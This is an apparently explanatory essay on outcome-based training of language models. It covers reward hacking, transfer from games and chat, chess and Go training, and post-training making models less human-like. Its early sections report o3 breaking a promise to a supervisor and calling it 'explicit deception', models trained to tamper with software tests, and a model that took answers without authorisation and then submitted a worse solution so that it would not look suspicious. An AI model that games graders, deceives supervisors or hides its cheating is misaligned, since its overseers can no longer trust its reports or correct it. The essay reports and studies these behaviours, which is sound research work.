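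They then applied it to four snapshots of o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

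| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it learned from any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so learning this didn't make it less honest. It seems to have already been acting as if finishing was what counted, and it became honest when it learned that honesty would score better. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

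This evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The finished o3 also had safety training. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. But the result fits OpenAI's observation that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common in o3's reasoning during the same kind of training.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to tamper with software tests when Redwood Research trained them with rewards for passing those tests. In one set of programming tasks, the trained version of GPT-OSS had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so at least the GPT-OSS version had probably learned something more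 general than how to edit a test file.

### Do people do the same?

Most of these strategies have familiar human versions. Krakovna and colleagues compare reward hacking to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. IBM Research compares the models that behaved only during tests to Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during inspections. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as quickly as possible, search for bugs much like the ones in Q*bert and hide-and-seek.

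People may still take far longer to find such tricks. Fortune (2024) recounts how Tetris players reached level 30 in 2011 by vibrating their fingers to move the controls faster than the game's built-in speed. They were stuck at level 35 in 2018, until a technique using several fingers took one player to level 95 in 2022. The game's developers had not planned for anyone to get that far. At one minute per game, a person would need more than 700 years of continuous play to match the 380 million games of hide-and-seek that came before box surfing. In such cases, people and AI systems therefore do differ in how much they search, even though a person can understand the trick in a few seconds.

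Search explains less about language models' exploits, which are often obvious. People can think of claiming that a wrong answer is right without making millions of attempts, but knowing it is dishonest or fearing the consequences usually stops them.

Deliberately using a loophole requires understanding both the literal meaning of a request and what the person wants. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes (2025)* gives the example of someone who is asked for "some" of a thing and hands over one, knowing that the other person wanted more. Children do this too. In the promise experiment, o3 showed that it understood the request when it recalled that the leadership wanted honesty and described its own plan as "explicit deception", which it then carried out. This doesn't fit the explanation that models misunderstand what people mean. The Harvard cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman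 says that models can't yet infer the spirit of a request from its literal words, as children learn to do, according to Simanaitis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Loopholes*.

A lack of scruples is a better explanation in that case. An outcome reward is the same for a dishonest success as for an honest one, unless the grader detects the dishonesty. People often have other reasons to be honest, including conscience and reputation. Scientific American describes experiments in which people and a language model were told to cheat partially, and the model behaved more dishonestly than the people did. The researchers attributed this partly to the model's difficulty with nuanced instructions, so the result doesn't clearly show that the model had weaker scruples.

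MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. This suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving, much as people who cheat make excuses.

People designed the loopholes in the vulnerability games, so the games could hardly have revealed an exploit that no person would think of. Unplanned cases are more informative. Højmark and colleagues describe one from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. As a careful human cheat would, it then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

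Exploits may be less human when the grader's weaknesses are unlike a person's. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that fooled human judges by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, a kind of trick people use too. A neural network that grades answers can make mistakes no person would make. OpenAI warned in 2016 that such a grader might give high rewards to behaviour that doesn't correspond to any reasonable goal. A model trained against such a grader could learn to produce text that earns full marks for reasons no reader can see.

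## Do the effects of outcome training spread to other tasks?

Language models that learn to exploit one grader sometimes exploit others, so outcome training can affect tasks it never included. A model trained on mathematics might also get better at reasoning in general. It might apply a particular strategy to unrelated tasks, as if a chess program that learned to sacrifice pieces began recommending similar sacrifices in business advice. Or it might become less like a person in everything it does, including tasks that aren't scored. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others, since a model can get better at algebra without learning any unusual strategy.

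### Mathematics, conversation and simple games

Skill is the easiest of the three to test. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how it transfers between problems that a program can check and open-ended conversation. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the problems and the reward together, but this study varied them separately. In its main comparison, every run began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, and used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts. In some runs a program checked the final answer, while in others a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences, scored the whole reply without seeing the correct answer.

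| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The conversation columns show how often another language model preferred the trained model's reply to one from a fixed comparison model. Training on chat raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but by much less than training on chat did, and more mathematics training would probably not have closed the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

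Strictly speaking, only the runs with checked answers used an outcome reward. The clearest result for outcome training is therefore in programming, where the score rose by 24 points although the training set contained almost no programming problems.

Yin and colleagues also examined why the mathematics scores rose. Answers that were wrong because of faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Badly formatted answers were rare from the start, so the gain did not come only from better formatting. The trained models also stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts. But in Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so this result doesn't show that the training added an ability. Training on just a thousand chat prompts raised the scores to 76.4% in mathematics and 83.5% in programming. That is too few chats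 to teach a model much of either subject, so the training probably improved its use of abilities it already had.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play, as DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. One network played both sides and received an outcome reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

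The two sides don't always have equal chances. Going first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for example. The researchers therefore kept a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and rewarded the model for beating it:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, advantage = R − b,

where R is the latest result and α, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on other tasks fell.

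With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, though none of the tests appeared in its training. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model raised it to 39.7%, about half the gain. Playing against a fixed opponent also helped less, because the model learned to exploit that opponent and then stopped improving.

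Liu and colleagues think three habits carried over. They had GPT-4.1 look for them in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems.

| Habit | Share of games, late in training | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

In one poker hand, for example, the model held the lowest card. It compared folding, which would lose one chip, with calling, which would lose two, and folded. In a mathematics problem, it tried n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found values that worked.

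The researchers treat these percentages as rates of transfer, but they only show that the model used the same methods in the games and in the other tasks. People also divide problems into cases, so the base model's training data must have included many examples. Even if these habits did carry over from the games, they are very common in human reasoning.

The games may mostly have taught the model to use its abilities in an orderly way. Before training, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at tic-tac-toe less often than a player making random moves would have. Afterwards it won 59.5% of its matches across six games, about the same as a model with ordinary instruction training (57.6%). Models that had already received post-training gained little on the eight tests (2.0 points for one and 1.4 for another).

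Together, the two studies make elicitation look even more likely. The same base model scored 78.2% on MATH500 after playing games, 79.2% after chat training and 79.8% after practising mathematics, though the studies tested it slightly differently. Three such different kinds of training would be unlikely to teach the same new mathematics, but they could easily bring out the same existing ability.

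### Teaching chess to a language model

Chess should be a good place to test whether outcome training can give a language model the strategies of a self-play program. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position and a list of the legal moves. One version of the reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. Another used a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move, so a decent move that wasn't the best still received some reward.

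The graded reward usually worked better. With the all-or-nothing reward, two of the three models failed to learn, possibly because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Even with the graded reward, the models levelled off at 25 to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with 60 to 80% for human experts.

Hwang and colleagues first suspected that the models didn't know how to reason about chess, so they trained two of them on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote much fuller analyses but solved no more puzzles, and Llama did worse. The researchers next tested what the models knew about chess before any of this training. Every model scored 0% when asked to write out the position after one to five moves, and none scored above 54% when asked which of two moves was better, which is about the same as guessing.

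The researchers who trained models on chess conclude that the models lacked basic knowledge of the game and that rewards alone could not supply it. Mathematics is different because pre-training text contains a lot of it. Their conclusion fits the experiment with invented string functions, in which outcome training taught a model to combine operations only after it had learned each one separately.

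Later work got better results by teaching the model chess before applying reinforcement learning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that plays chess better than leading open reasoning models. Training it to name the best move before reinforcement learning gave the strongest results, but its written reasoning then often did not match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves instead gave similar strength, and its reasoning agreed with its moves.

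Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, come closest to putting a self-play program's strategy into a general-purpose model. They had KataGo analyse more than 10 million Go positions and trained Qwen2.5 models on the results, mixed with examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the highest rewards for the moves KataGo rated best. The larger model chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions. When KataGo was set to imitate top human players, it did so in 87.8%, and when set to imitate beginners, in 67.4%. Models given reinforcement learning without first training on the KataGo examples never reached the beginners' level.

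The trained model often couldn't explain its moves. Strong amateurs checked its explanations for 218 correct moves and found 121 right, 60 unclear and 37 wrong.

When Ma and colleagues varied the number of Go examples in training from none to 10 million, the model's scores in mathematics and science barely changed. Copying KataGo's moves did not harm the model's general reasoning, but there was also no sign of the benefit that Liu and colleagues found from training on tic-tac-toe and poker.

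Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model directly to Leela's network, so that it could read Leela's activations while it wrote. The combined model, QUEEN, reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. An early version was rated 1782 with Leela, but 514 when the researchers gave it a written list of the pieces instead. QUEEN does not simply repeat Leela's choices, since it chose a different move 54% of the time in positions with at least five good moves. But it uses Leela's knowledge because its designers connected the two networks, and they also used Stockfish to correct its training data.

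No study appears to show a general-purpose language model picking up, without anyone intending it, a strategy that another program discovered through self-play. Few researchers have looked for such a case, and it is hard to say what behavior in drafting a legal contract would correspond to AlphaZero's willingness to sacrifice a queen. AlphaZero's knowledge is in a separate network, so a language model could learn it only from AlphaZero's moves or from what people have written about them.

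Chess would be a reasonable place to start looking. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would put both in the top tenth of Lichess players. Comparing their moves with those of Maia and Leela would show whether the two models play more like people or like a self-taught program.

### Predicting what people do

Testing whether post-training makes models less like people in general requires a record of human behaviour in many situations. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled such a record, called Psych-201. It contains about 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, including gambling tasks, memory tests, moral dilemmas and economic games. Each entry is a written transcript of one person's whole session.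 In one experiment, the participant reads a series of items such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for real words and another for invented ones.

A language model reads the transcript and, at each point where the person responded, assigns a probability to every possible response. Its score is the *negative log-likelihood*, −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the person's actual response, so lower scores are better. For example, the model scores 0.22 if it gave 80% to the key the person pressed and 1.20 if it gave 30%.

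Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. On average, the post-trained versions predicted people's behavior less accurately. The difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

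These effects are small. If the scores followed bell curves, an effect of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model was worse than one from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the effects are very consistent, with the base model doing better in almost every direct comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from one generation to the next.

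| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-trained models (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening gap comes from what Alibaba did to them afterwards.

Post-trained models might do worse only because they are overconfident. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and the base model gives it a probability of 60%. The model's average score is then 0.67. If post-training raises that probability to 95%, the average score worsens to 1.23, even though A is still the model's most probable response and still matches 60% of people. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's most probable response matched the person's. The post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so post-training must have changed some of the most probable responses,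 and overconfidence can explain at most part of the gap.

We can't tell from this study how much of the change comes from outcome rewards. Developers of instruction-trained and reasoning models combine examples, human preferences and rewards for correct answers, and Binz and colleagues did not separate their effects. Their results for another model, Centaur, suggest that the goal of post-training matters more than whether a model has had any. Centaur's developers trained it to imitate participants in an earlier, smaller collection of experiments, and it became better than its base model at predicting people's behavior in new experiments (d = 0.28).

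A model could also predict people's behavior without sharing it, just as a good novelist can predict what a reckless character will do without being reckless. The result is easier to understand if, as the persona selection model suggests, the Assistant's traits affect other text the model writes, including its guesses about strangers. However, adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, didn't help and changed the predictions by at most 0.02 in either direction.

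The models in Yin and colleagues' main comparison would allow a cleaner test, since they differ only in their prompts and reward. Running them on Psych-201 would show whether training with rewards based on checked answers makes a model worse at predicting people's behavior, and whether it does so more than training with a reward model.

### More reasoning, less giving

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models make their own choices instead of predicting someone else's. In their *public goods game*, four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to put them into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player ends up with more by keeping the points, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with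 200.

The researchers also used a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who then receives double. They compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025 and ran each game 100 times.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed to the pot | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
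| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

Every pair moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Claude remained generous, and DeepSeek-V3 was already selfish without a reasoning mode.

Models that contribute less can lower earnings for the whole group, including themselves. When Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o then gave less and less, while o1 gave somewhat more.

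Li and Shirado got a similar effect without any training. When they prompted GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps before deciding, the share of games in which it contributed fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. So working through the payoffs may be enough to make a model less generous. Reasoning models receive a great deal of outcome training, but that training may matter mainly because it makes them do this without being asked.

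Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning models inherited a competitive outlook from poker programs, whose developers pioneered some of the techniques used to build these models. That would be a case of an attitude spreading from games, but they offer no direct evidence for it. The experiment with GPT-4o suggests a simpler cause, because it involved no poker program.

People may behave in much the same way. The paper's title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly gave more than those who took their time, although later researchers have disputed what this means. If thinking for longer does make people give less, o1 behaved like a person who had thought for longer.

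### Strange or just textbook?

A model can differ from people by being more rational. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the standard answer in game theory is to keep the points, and economics students learn why. A model that always does this may be unlike most people, but people worked out its strategy and can easily understand it.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-training often moves models in this direction. They compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted human decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and negotiation, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in games that people played only once, the post-trained model did better in 57 comparisons and worse in 14, and in choices between lotteries it did better in 62 and worse in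 28.

The researchers explain this by how closely people follow textbook game theory. In one-off games, human choices agreed fairly well with the Nash equilibrium, and the post-trained models' predictions matched it more closely than the base models' did. Once a game has a history, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and post-trained models underpredict this behaviour. The advantage also switched within single games. In bargaining, the post-trained models predicted the first round better, by 61 comparisons to 32, but the base models predicted later rounds better, by 82 to 4.

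These results seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every area they tested, including choices between gambles. But the two studies used different measures. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which doesn't penalise an overconfident model as long as its probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. The transcripts in Psych-201 also cover whole sessions, so a model has to follow how each person's behaviour develops.

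"Textbook" is also a loose description, because it covers at least two standards: how a considerate person is supposed to act and what game theory recommends. GPT-4o gave away its points in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas, which is considerate but the opposite of what game theory recommends. Training on human approval may favour the considerate choice, while long reasoning may lead to the one game theory recommends. Even the reasoning models did not follow game theory consistently. When o1 was free to share 100 points with a stranger who could do nothing in return, it gave away 42 on average. R1 refused offers of less than about 22 points out of 100, although a purely self-interested player would accept anything above zero.

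Rationality can't explain everything that Binz and colleagues found either. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in reasoning and the psychology of language. In reasoning, a model trained to be right will naturally fail to predict human mistakes. But the language tasks include ones such as saying the first word that comes to mind, and many of these have no correct answer. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on them because they are models of human language, and that training them for any other purpose makes them worse at modeling it. That would make post-trained models less like people without making them more rational, but nobody has yet shown that their responses follow a strategy of their own.
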